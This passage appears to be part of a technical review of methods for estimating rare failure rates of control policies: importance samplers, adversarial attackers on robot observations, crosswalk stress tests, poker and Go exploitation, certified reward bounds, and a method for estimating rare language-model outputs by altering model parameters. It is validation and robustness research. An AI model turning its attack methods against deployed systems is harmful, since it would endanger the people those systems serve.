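Xu and colleagues' figures for the junction show only that their estimate has the right order of magnitude, although they describe it as converging to the true value within about 1,000 episodes. With a spread of 169%, a single estimate could easily be several times too high. Plain Monte Carlo needs 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single crash at the junction, but on the lander it was more precise than their method.

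One source of error is that APE reports the learned value v at the starting state as its estimate, so any error in v is also an error in the estimate. A tester could instead freeze the adversary and average the weighted scores of new runs. This seems worthwhile at the junction, where the adversary caused a crash in 75% of runs. But the cross-entropy method caused crashes even more often and still estimated a failure rate of practically zero, probably because it concentrated on a small part of the failures.

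### Policy gradients with several proposals

Corso and colleagues (2022) minimise the forward KL. Their policy-gradient version draws a batch of runs and updates the network to make the noise values in each failing run more probable, in proportion to the run's weight. This is an ordinary policy-gradient update with the weighted score wF as the reward. Early batches contain no real failures, so the method starts with a cost threshold low enough that a fixed share of runs count as failures, then raises it towards γ. The value-based version learns V, much as APE does.

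To cover several failure modes, they train up to four proposals at once. They assign each run to the proposal that gives it the highest density, and train each proposal only on its own runs. They then compute the weights with the balance heuristic.

The experiment tested a hand-written controller that balances a pendulum for 20 time steps under random torques. The pendulum can fall left or right. With continuous torques, the failure probability is 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

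| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy method | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Policy gradient | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Value-based | 56% | 30% | 34% |

With one proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were 51% too low on average, with a spread of 2%. The spread was small because each estimate counted only one of the two falls. The forward KL did not prevent this because the gradient came from runs drawn from the proposal itself. When there were two proposals, each one specialised in one direction.

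The 10% error is about as small as this experiment can measure. The reference value comes from five million plain runs, which should contain about 98 failures, so its own standard error is about 10%.

Each value-based proposal attempted both falls instead of specialising in one. Corso and colleagues suspect this happened because the proposals trained on a shared store of past runs. Adding a defensive share of nominal runs did not improve the results. Starting the network close to p helped in most cases, because the first importance weights were then close to 1. Both versions failed in early experiments with many disturbances per time step, such as those on a robot's many sensor readings.

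### The same target without reinforcement learning

Delecki and colleagues also minimise the forward KL, but replace the weighted gradient with a Markov chain. Their method keeps a pool of N trajectories. In each round it draws N new ones from the current proposal and lets each new trajectory τ′ replace an old one τ with probability

min(1, w̃(τ′)/w̃(τ))

where w̃ is the importance weight times a smoothed failure score that rises from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold. After many rounds, the pool approximates the distribution of failures in normal operation. The network then trains to make the trajectories in the pool more probable, with no weights in the gradient, so a single extreme weight can't dominate an update. The final estimate uses the ordinary weights of all the runs drawn along the way, each with the proposal in force at the time.

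The experiment compared the method with a policy-gradient sampler like the one Corso and colleagues built. Each of the ten trials had 50,000 runs, and the numbers are absolute errors averaged over the trials.

| Problem | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | Policy gradient | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
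| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The policy-gradient sampler did worse than counting on every problem except the pendulum. On both aircraft problems, its estimates were 91% too low on average. Delecki and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the weighted gradient, which grows with the length of the run and the number of disturbances. But the comparison may be unfair to the older method. Its 47% error on the pendulum is close to the error Corso and colleagues found with one proposal, and they got an error of 10% with two.

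The Markov-chain method uses a single Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the state. In the pendulum problem, it pushes the pendulum in whichever direction it already leans, so small random differences early on make some runs fall to one side and some to the other. A simple distribution can therefore cover several failure modes when the state is enough to tell which one the run is approaching.

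The F-16 result is the most relevant here because the sampler changes only the observation noise. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 million runs to reach a standard error of 10%, about thirty times as many as the method needed, counting the runs it used for training.

### Shifting the noise towards a known attack

An attacker from adaptive stress testing has a single preferred disturbance in each state. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a presentation from NASA, turn it into a proposal by moving the nominal distribution. If the attacker would choose π*(s) in state s, the sampler draws from

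q(x | s) = ε p(x) + (1 − ε) p(x + E[X] − π*(s))

The first term keeps a share ε of the noise nominal. The second has the same shape as the nominal noise but is centred on the value the attacker chooses. The result, called a surrogate environment, gives every noise value a known density without further training.

In their toy problem, random sideways pushes carry an object off a runway. An exact formula gives a failure probability of 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and ten million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would take about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure. Still, the standard error is 42% of the estimate, about what plain Monte Carlo would give after six failures, so the weights must have been very uneven.

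This method chooses between nominal and shifted noise at every time step, so the bound of 1/ε on each step's weight multiplies over the run. Lipkis and Agogino later used the attacker to start a Markov chain of failures instead, partly to avoid unstable weights.

They also tested ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, which works from a large lookup table. The attacker chose how the aircraft turned, climbed and accelerated, and caused a near collision in 97% of its runs, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the system fails in normal operation.

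### Predicting failure before the run begins

Supervised learning can also train a network to recognize dangerous situations from past runs and their outcomes. But a reliable policy produces almost no failures to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues use failures from earlier stages of the policy's training, when it was weaker. Their network takes the starting condition and the training stage as input and predicts the chance of failure f.

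Weaker policies fail more often, so f is usually too high, but as with V, only its relative values matter. The sampler draws starting conditions from p, keeping each with probability fᵅ, until it keeps one. It runs the simulation only from that condition. The weight is the average of fᵅ under p, divided by fᵅ for the kept condition. Computing the average takes many evaluations of the network but no simulations.

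For an estimate within a factor of three of the truth in 95% of trials, the method needed far fewer episodes than plain Monte Carlo:

| Task | Plain Monte Carlo | With the predictor | Saving in estimation | Median saving in finding one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold | 3,100-fold |

The same network therefore saves much more work in finding a failure than in estimating the failure rate. Finding a failure requires the network to be right about only one dangerous starting condition, while every dangerous condition it ranks too low makes the estimate less accurate.

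Uesato and colleagues take the estimation result as evidence that the predictor covers all the important failures. This evidence is weak, because an estimate can miss half of μ and still fall within the tolerance of a factor of three, although they report similar results for other tolerances. The approach also depends on the final policy failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If retraining removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor has no examples of the new kind.

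He and colleagues apply a similar idea to robots in 2026. Their criticality world model is a small network that scores how likely a situation is to end in failure, and it doesn't predict what happens in between. For the four-legged Go2, the last four time steps before a failure count as dangerous examples. At each step of an evaluation run, the model scores 10,000 possible pieces of terrain, and the sampler picks one with probability

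q(u) = (1 − ε) C(u)/ΣC + ε/10,000

where C(u) is the score of terrain u and ε is 0.01. If no score exceeds 0.3, it picks uniformly. In about 120,000 runs, the original walking policy failed at least 681 times, whereas plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures.

They also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, with 50 trials at weighted starting positions. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The improved policy's was 3.7%, with an interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. That second interval implies a relative standard error of about 36%, compared with about 72% for 50 unweighted trials at the same failure rate. The effective sample size of all the weights was only 12.44 because the harmless trials made the weights uneven, but this unevenness did not add to the error of the estimate.

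The same model's scores determine which situations the specialist policy trains on, when it takes over, and which conditions the test includes. If the model gives a dangerous situation a low score, the specialist doesn't train on it, the original policy stays in control, and the test rarely includes it. A second model, trained on separate data and used only for evaluation, would reduce the chance that the test also misses that situation.

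He and colleagues extend research on driving by Feng and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). A 2026 follow-up by the same group concentrates training on avoidable crashes and near misses, then combines a specialist driver with a rule for when that driver should take over.

### Generative models as proposals

DiffTilt, Khandait and colleagues' method, uses a diffusion model to generate an input and the system's response together. A second network, trained on real simulations, scores how close each pair comes to failure. This score steers the diffusion model towards the tilted distribution p·exp(βS), where S is the score and β has the same role as 1/L.

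The sampler generates the input and response together because a failure often requires both a rare input and a rare response to it. If a share δ of inputs is dangerous and a share ε of the runs from those inputs fails, a sampler that draws inputs from their usual distribution needs about 1/(δε) runs to see one failure. Tilting the joint distribution of inputs and responses toward failure raises both shares at once. In a deterministic system, the input determines the response, so the method reduces to importance sampling over inputs.

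DiffTilt is designed to find failures, and Khandait and colleagues state that its diffusion model need not represent the tested system faithfully. This is an advantage for a search, because the simulator checks each candidate anyway, but a problem for estimating the failure rate. Weights relative to the diffusion model give the failure probability under that model, which equals μ only if the model reproduces the nominal distribution.

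In language models, the randomness comes from the choice of each token, a word or part of a word. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces a given rare output in response to a fixed prompt. The method samples from a proposal, which is the same model with slightly altered parameters. The proposal has a known probability for every token, so the tester can compute the weight of a whole answer. The method finds the alteration by following the gradient of a smooth substitute for the rare event, so the search needs no examples of the event itself.

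Yang and colleagues observe that a good search signal is not enough to make a stable proposal. Training that makes the event more common can also concentrate the samples on a few easily found ways of producing it, which leaves huge weights for the rest. They therefore add a penalty at each token for departing from the original model, as in the KL-penalised objective. They adjust the penalty's strength during training, raising it if the effective sample size falls, which in effect chooses L automatically.

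They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ that depend on the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, estimates from 128 samples for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ had a typical 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. An estimate that far off is still informative when the alternative is to see no events at all.

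Two other methods that use a search signal sometimes failed on the same events. One reinforced outputs that had come close to the event, and the other used a score to guide a Markov chain that changed the text piece by piece. The Markov chain found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### What each sampler disturbs

These samplers differ in what they alter and in whether training produced the policy under test:

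| Work | Reinforcement learning? | What the sampler alters | Was the tested policy learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | No, supervised learning | Starting pose or track shape | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Lava, another car, or control commands | Only on the grid |
| Corso and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Torque on a pendulum | No |
| Lipkis and Agogino | Yes, for the attacker | Sideways pushes; aircraft manoeuvres | No |
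| Delecki and colleagues | No, Markov chain | Torque, another aircraft, a pedestrian, observation noise | No |
| He and colleagues | No, supervised learning | Terrain or object position | Yes |
| Khandait and colleagues | No, diffusion model | Steering and speed of a tractor with a trailer | No policy in that task |
| Yang and colleagues | No, gradient search | The model's own choice of tokens | Yes |

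Only Delecki and colleagues alter observation noise. They do so in the F-16 test and in the crosswalk test, where they also alter the pedestrian's movement. Both tests use hand-written controllers. The weights would be equally valid for a learned policy, so a tester could apply the Markov-chain method to one without changing the formulas, but the estimates might be less accurate. A neural network can respond very differently to two nearly identical readings, so its failures may lie in many small, scattered regions of the noise that a single Gaussian per state can't fit.

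## Does tree search do better than a plain reinforcement-learning attack?

A tester who only wants to see a learned policy fail can leave out the nominal distribution and the weights. Much of the research on altered observations does this, limiting the size of each observation error and training an attacker to do as much damage as possible within that limit. The result shows how badly the policy can perform, but not how often it will perform badly. Such an attacker is a direct alternative to tree search for finding failures, and some published comparisons favor the attacker while others favor tree search.

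### Training an attacker on observation errors

Let B(s) be the set of observations that the attacker may show the policy in state s, such as every reading within 0.15 of its true value. The attacker picks ŝ from B(s), the policy acts on ŝ, and the true state moves on from s. Since the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write the lowest expected reward that an attacker can force from state s as

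U(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + λU(s′)]

Here r is the policy's reward for the step and λ is a discount factor below 1. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any first guess provably converges to the correct U. The equation resembles the rule for the failure probability V, except that it takes a minimum over errors instead of an average, so it doesn't depend on the nominal distribution of the noise.

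Tree search and reinforcement learning can both solve this problem. A tree stores values for one starting state, whereas a trained network gives an answer for every state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a network as the attacker. The network outputs an error for each reading, which is clipped to the limit, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Training requires running the policy but doesn't require its gradients.

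The tested policies control four simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. The table gives the average total reward over 50 runs. The strongest earlier attack first learns how good each action is for the fixed policy, then searches for the allowed observation that triggers the worst action.

| Robot | No errors | Random errors | Strongest earlier attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
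| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

In each row of the table, all the errors stay within the same limit. A negative reward means the robot moved backwards. For the two strongest attacks, the table gives the lowest reward over many settings. A full evaluation in the paper uses hundreds of attackers against one policy, so finding a strong attack takes much more computation than one training run.

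Such failures can occur even when the policy isn't a neural network. Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid world, and an attacker that could shift the observed position by one cell still made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly.

### Why the damage score is not a failure rate

For Ant, random errors reduce the reward by about 7%, while the trained attacker makes the robot walk backwards with errors no larger. Neither result gives the chance that ordinary noise would make it walk backwards. If an attack pushes each of Ant's 111 readings to its limit, random errors match all the directions at a single time step with probability 2⁻¹¹¹, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. Many of those directions may not matter, so the true chance of a similar failure could be far higher. Even 50 random-error runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

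The limit may also fit the sensor poorly. Suppose the nominal noise is Gaussian and the limit is two standard deviations. With 111 independent readings, at least one lies outside the limit in 99% of time steps. An attacker that keeps every reading within the limit therefore tests only combinations that ordinary noise almost never produces.

Ranking policies by damage score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by performance under ordinary noise. Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a training method that penalises a policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. On HalfCheetah, a policy trained this way earned a reward of 3,028 under the trained attacker, compared with −660 for the ordinary policy. Under random errors, it earned 3,619, less than the ordinary policy's 5,486. Which policy is better depends on whether the tester expects deliberate tampering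 or sensor noise.

The ranking can also change with the size of the errors. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses observation attacks mainly to train more robust policies. The attack takes its direction from the gradients of the policy and its value network. A second value network sets the attack's strength in each state so that a chosen share of the gap between the normal and the worst-case reward remains achievable. On HalfCheetah, policies trained against one constant strength were robust at that strength but much less so at others. Training with a preserved share of 0.6 gave better results across the range of strengths, based on three training runs per setting.

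A plain reinforcement-learning attacker is also a poor proposal distribution for importance sampling, even with randomness added to its errors before clipping. Clipping puts many errors exactly at the limit, where continuous nominal noise has probability zero, so those samples get an importance weight of zero.

### The crosswalk comparison

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared tree search with a trained attacker on the same task. A car approaches a crosswalk at up to 25 miles per hour. At every time step, the attacker chooses two accelerations for each pedestrian and four errors in the car's readings of that pedestrian's position and velocity. A filter smooths the readings before they reach the driving program.

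Both methods search for a high-scoring collision in three scenes. In the first, a pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the lane. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away, and the third has two pedestrians. The comparison counts the simulator steps each method uses. The table also gives the steps for a single tree search, which is the reported number divided by 100.

| Scene | MCTS, reported | MCTS, one search | Trained attacker |
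|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 4.91 × 10⁸ | 4.91 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁵ |
| 4 metres | 1.85 × 10⁶ | 1.85 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁵ |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 × 10⁹ | 1.61 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10⁶ |

Koren and colleagues conclude that the trained attacker needs less than 1% of the steps that MCTS does, but by their own figures it needed 43% in the 4-metre scene. Its advantage in the other scenes depends heavily on how they count steps. They averaged the number of steps MCTS took over 100 searches, then multiplied it by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. They didn't multiply the trained attacker's steps, although its training is also random. Compared with a single search, the trained attacker needed about a sixth as many steps in the 2-metre scene and a sixteenth as many with two pedestrians, but 43 times as many in the 4-metre scene.

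The stopping rules also differ, this time in favour of MCTS. The MCTS count stops when a simulation first hits a pedestrian, while the attacker's count runs until training has converged on a good solution. The MCTS count therefore excludes any further search needed to find the final path, whose score the study reports.

In the 4-metre scene, one tree search took the equivalent of only 185 full-length runs. The failure was easy to find, because a pedestrian who keeps walking at the usual speed should collide with the car. Plain Monte Carlo might have found that failure at once, but the study doesn't include that method as a baseline.

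The two methods also received different information. MCTS chose random seeds and identified each situation by the seeds it had already chosen. The trained attacker received the relative positions and velocities of the car and the pedestrians, so it could apply what it learned in one run to similar situations in others. With two pedestrians, a single seed set the behaviour of both, so MCTS couldn't improve one pedestrian's path without changing the other's. The experiment can't separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the search method.

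In a later crosswalk study, Koren and Kochenderfer found instead that tree search did better in the medium version, which leaves the miss distance out of the score. A gradient-based attacker learns little when every run in a batch ends with nearly the same penalty, but tree search can come across a failure in a single simulation and return to it.

### What "more likely" means in that study

The trained attacker also found failures with better scores. A path's score is the sum of −log(1 + M) over its time steps, where M is the distance of the chosen numbers from their means, in standard deviations.

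| Scene | MCTS | MCTS, sensor noise set to zero | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 4 metres | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

If six numbers follow their nominal distribution, one step lowers the score by about 1.2 on average, so a score of −38 is what 32 steps of ordinary noise would give. The trained attacker's score of −1.7 is little more than the drop from one ordinary step, so almost all of its numbers must be very close to zero. Such a path has a high probability density, but ordinary noise hardly ever produces it. A vector of six nominal values falls within a distance of 0.1 of its mean only about twice in 100 million steps.

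MCTS used seeds to sample from the nominal distribution, so it couldn't set the noise to zero. When Koren and colleagues recomputed the MCTS scores without the sensor noise, most of the gap in the 2-metre scene disappeared. The remaining gap was larger in the other two scenes.

This score, like the one Koren and Kochenderfer used, favours a few large errors over many moderate ones. One step at a distance of 8 and seven at zero receive a total penalty of 2.2, while eight steps at a distance of 1 receive 5.5. Under a Gaussian, the eight moderate steps have a density about 10¹² times that of the sequence with one large step.

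The study is weak evidence about observation noise. Koren and colleagues report that the pedestrian's movement mattered much more than the sensor errors, and that the trained attacker's solutions contained hardly any noise. The driving program was a hand-written rule that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, and the study describes it as unsafe. A learned policy that fails only after a particular series of misreadings would be a very different target.

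### Search and learning together in games

Research on games offers evidence about attacks on learned policies, because a player whose opponent has a fixed strategy faces a single-agent decision problem, as does an attacker who alters a policy's observations. The strategy that wins the most against a fixed opponent is called a best response to that opponent, and computing it exactly is infeasible in large games.

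Poker researchers often use local best response, a substitute that takes less computation. According to *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, this method looks one action ahead and assumes that both players then check or call until the end of the hand. The benchmark also defines an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the fixed program.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) combine search with training in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their attacker runs MCTS before each move, guided by a neural network that estimates the value of positions and suggests moves. The search results then train the network, as in AlphaZero. In games with hidden cards, the search draws the opponent's cards from their exact probabilities given the opponent's known strategy. Timbers, Bard and colleagues call this method ISMCTS-BR in the version published in 2022.

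In a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, an exact best response to a player who acts at random wins 8,800 units per thousand hands, where a unit is the larger of the two forced bets. ISMCTS-BR reached 90% of this and local best response, a one-step rule, reached 65%. Against a player who always calls, local best response reached 99% and ISMCTS-BR 97%, because local best response makes an assumption that describes that player exactly. In the 2020 version, the combined method reached 99% against the random player but only 69% against the caller. A learned attack can fall well short of the worst case, and the shortfall varies with the details of training.

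This comparison doesn't show what tree search adds to reinforcement learning, because local best response uses no training. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues (2020), who tuned their attacker, ISMCTS-BR, on games with hidden information. They found that the number of simulations per move had a massive effect, while different network designs and exploration constants gave broadly similar results. Deeper search therefore seems to help a trained attacker, although each extra simulation adds computation. Comparing attackers with and without search at the same total computation would show what search adds in these games, and the trained attacker in *OpenHoldem* would be a suitable comparison for ISMCTS-BR.

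An attacker that uses search can still fail to learn if its target rarely loses. Timbers and colleagues (2020) trained their own version of AlphaZero on chess and attacked it at several stages of its training. The attacker learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 steps onwards. The researchers suspect it never found a first win and so had nothing to learn from. A tester faces the same problem when a policy almost never fails.

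In Go, the attack succeeded however many simulations the defending AlphaZero program used for each move, though a program that searched more took longer to beat. Even without search, the program's network won every game against two established Go programs. The attacker learned to keep playing until the board was nearly full. The program then passed, which ended the game, while its network predicted a certain win. The attacker had won under the scoring rule of most computer Go software, which doesn't remove dead stones before scoring. Human players would have removed those stones and counted the game as a win for the program.

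Timbers and colleagues (2020) suggest that the program was trained on boards like these only at the start and had since forgotten how they end. The network gave passing so little prior probability that the search examined it only at the end of the game, and even then the search relied too much on the network's wrong value estimate. The failure is real under the software's rules, but it also shows that an attacker may find a flaw in the scoring before one in the play, so a tester should examine the failures before counting them.

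Training the attack took a day, with 64 specialised processors playing games and 4 training the network. Where an exact answer is possible, finding it takes far less computation. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, computing an exact best response took 30 microseconds, while the trained attack took 150 seconds.

### Why an opponent is not noise

Observation noise changes only what the policy receives, so the policy might recover by waiting for a better reading. An opponent's move in Go changes the board itself, and a later reading can't undo it.

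The larger difference is that sensor noise follows a distribution that a tester can measure, so each failure has a definite probability in normal operation. Go has no nominal distribution of opponents. The full-board trick may never occur against ordinary players, yet a player who knows it can use it in every game. Timbers and colleagues (2022) make the related point that an agent's results in practice depend on which other agents it is assumed to meet.

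An estimate of the failure rate must also include failures that an intelligent opponent would never choose because another attack works better. The game results are therefore most useful to someone who expects tampering, such as a false GPS signal. For natural noise, they show only that search can help training find weaknesses in a learned policy.

### Exhaustive search and guaranteed rewards

If an attack lowers a policy's reward to 10, the worst case is 10 or lower. A stronger attack might reach 5, so the result doesn't guarantee a minimum reward. A certificate does, by proving that no attack within the noise limit can push the reward below some value. If that value is 4, the worst case lies between 4 and 10.

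Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use an exhaustive tree to compute such certificates. Their method applies to policies that choose among a few actions by comparing estimated values. It first smooths the values by averaging them over many observations with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Smoothed values can't change abruptly, so a small observation error can't change the policy's choice. If q₁ and q₂ are the smoothed values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the choice stays the same for any error vector shorter than

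R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With values of 0.8 and 0.5 and σ = 0.1, R is 0.042. If a third action has a value of 0.3, an error has to be at least 0.068 long to trigger it.

A limit ε on the error length therefore determines which actions an attacker could cause in each state. With ε = 0.05, only the best two actions are possible in this example, so the tree needs just two branches there, even though the noise can take infinitely many values. The search follows every branch to the end of the run, and the lowest total reward on any path is the guaranteed minimum. The method then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree.

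The tree can grow very quickly. If two actions are possible at each step, there are about a million paths after 20 steps and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. Wu and colleagues limit the growth by pruning and by storing results for reuse. Their guarantee requires a deterministic environment and covers the smoothed policy rather than the original. Each radius comes from a finite sample of noise, so it holds only at a chosen confidence level.

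The method was applied to policies trained in nine ways. In the Atari game Freeway, the guaranteed reward equalled the reward under a gradient-based attack over a wide range of error sizes, so the attack had found the worst case. In Pong, the method gave useful guarantees only for very small errors. Some policies performed equally well under attack but had very different guarantees, so a tester who used only the attack could not have told them apart.

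### From a certificate to a failure probability

A certificate does not depend on the nominal distribution, but a tester can combine the two to bound μ. Suppose that a policy takes six readings at each of 200 steps, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation η. If a certificate rules out failure for every error vector shorter than 6η, the policy can fail only in runs where at least one vector is that long or longer. This happens in about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ of nominal runs, so μ is at most about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. Extending the certificate to 7.1η lowers the bound to about 10⁻⁶. Plain testing would need three million clean runs to establish the same bound.

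A certificate that wide is hard to get. With action values of 0.8 and 0.5, a radius of 6η requires σ to be about 14η, so the smoothed policy would have to drive well while averaging over observations with about fourteen times the sensor's noise. The bound may also be far above the true failure probability, because most large errors are harmless.

Wu and colleagues also prove a result that works in the other direction, from random noise to attacks. Suppose that a policy fails with probability μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and someone adds a further error of length at most ε at each of H steps, chosen in advance. An inequality in their proof implies that the new failure probability is at most

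Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε√H/σ)

With μ = 10⁻⁴, H = 100 and ε = σ/10, the bound is 0.33%. With ε = σ/2, it rises to 90%, which is too high to be useful. A low failure rate under ordinary noise therefore gives some protection against very slight tampering, but this protection soon disappears as the tampering grows.

### A fair test

The main studies each lack something that a comparison of failure estimates would need:

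| Work | Tested policy | Method | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | Hand-written | Tree and trained attacker, separately | Known distribution | Steps and path score |
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Learned | Trained attacker | Size limit only | Reward under attack |
| Timbers and colleagues (2022) | Learned and simple rules | Tree and training combined | None, an opponent | Winnings |
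| Wu and colleagues | Learned, then smoothed | Exhaustive tree | Size limit only | Guaranteed reward |
| Delecki and colleagues | Hand-written | Trained sampler | Known distribution | Failure probability |

A fair test would use one learned policy and one nominal distribution, with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 100 million plain runs give about 10,000 failures and a reference value with a standard error of 1%. This is practical in a fast simulator, such as one of a braking car. If failures were much rarer, the reference value would be too uncertain for judging the methods.

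The test should compare four samplers: plain Monte Carlo, a frozen tree, a trained network, and a network trained on the tree's own runs. The Markov-chain method of Delecki and colleagues is the natural choice for the trained network because it had the smallest errors in their tests. Each sampler should use a defensive mixture for its final runs. A plain reinforcement-learning attacker can be included in the search part of the test but not the estimation part.

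All the samplers need the same access to the simulator. The experiment should run once with the true state available and direct control of the noise, and once with only seeds and the history of earlier choices. If the trained network does better only in the first version, its advantage comes from the extra information rather than the method.

The budget should cover every simulator step, including those for tuning, searching, training and the final weighted runs. Steps are a better unit than runs because failing runs often end early. Budgets equivalent to 50,000 and 500,000 full runs would be informative. Plain Monte Carlo would then have standard errors of about 45% and 14%, and any method with a larger error at the same budget is a worse use of those steps. The report should also give the computing time outside the simulator, since training a network and updating a tree take different amounts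 of time.

Each procedure should run from the first search to the final estimate at least 50 times, with new random seeds each time. With 50 runs, the measured typical error is accurate to about 10%, compared with 22% for ten runs. The score for estimation should be the error against the reference value, not the spread of the estimates.

To score the search, the tester should sort the reference failures into modes before seeing the other results. A mode with 1% of the failure probability will appear about 100 times in the reference sample. The score is the share of the failure probability in the modes the method found, along with the number of steps to the first failure.

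The starting conditions may determine which method does better, because tree search generally needs a new tree for each start, while the reinforcement-learning attack can reuse its network. Tree search is more likely to do better with a single start and a few critical time steps, and the reinforcement-learning attack with thousands of different starts or many noise values at each step. The test should therefore include both a fixed start and a random one, with the same total budget for each.
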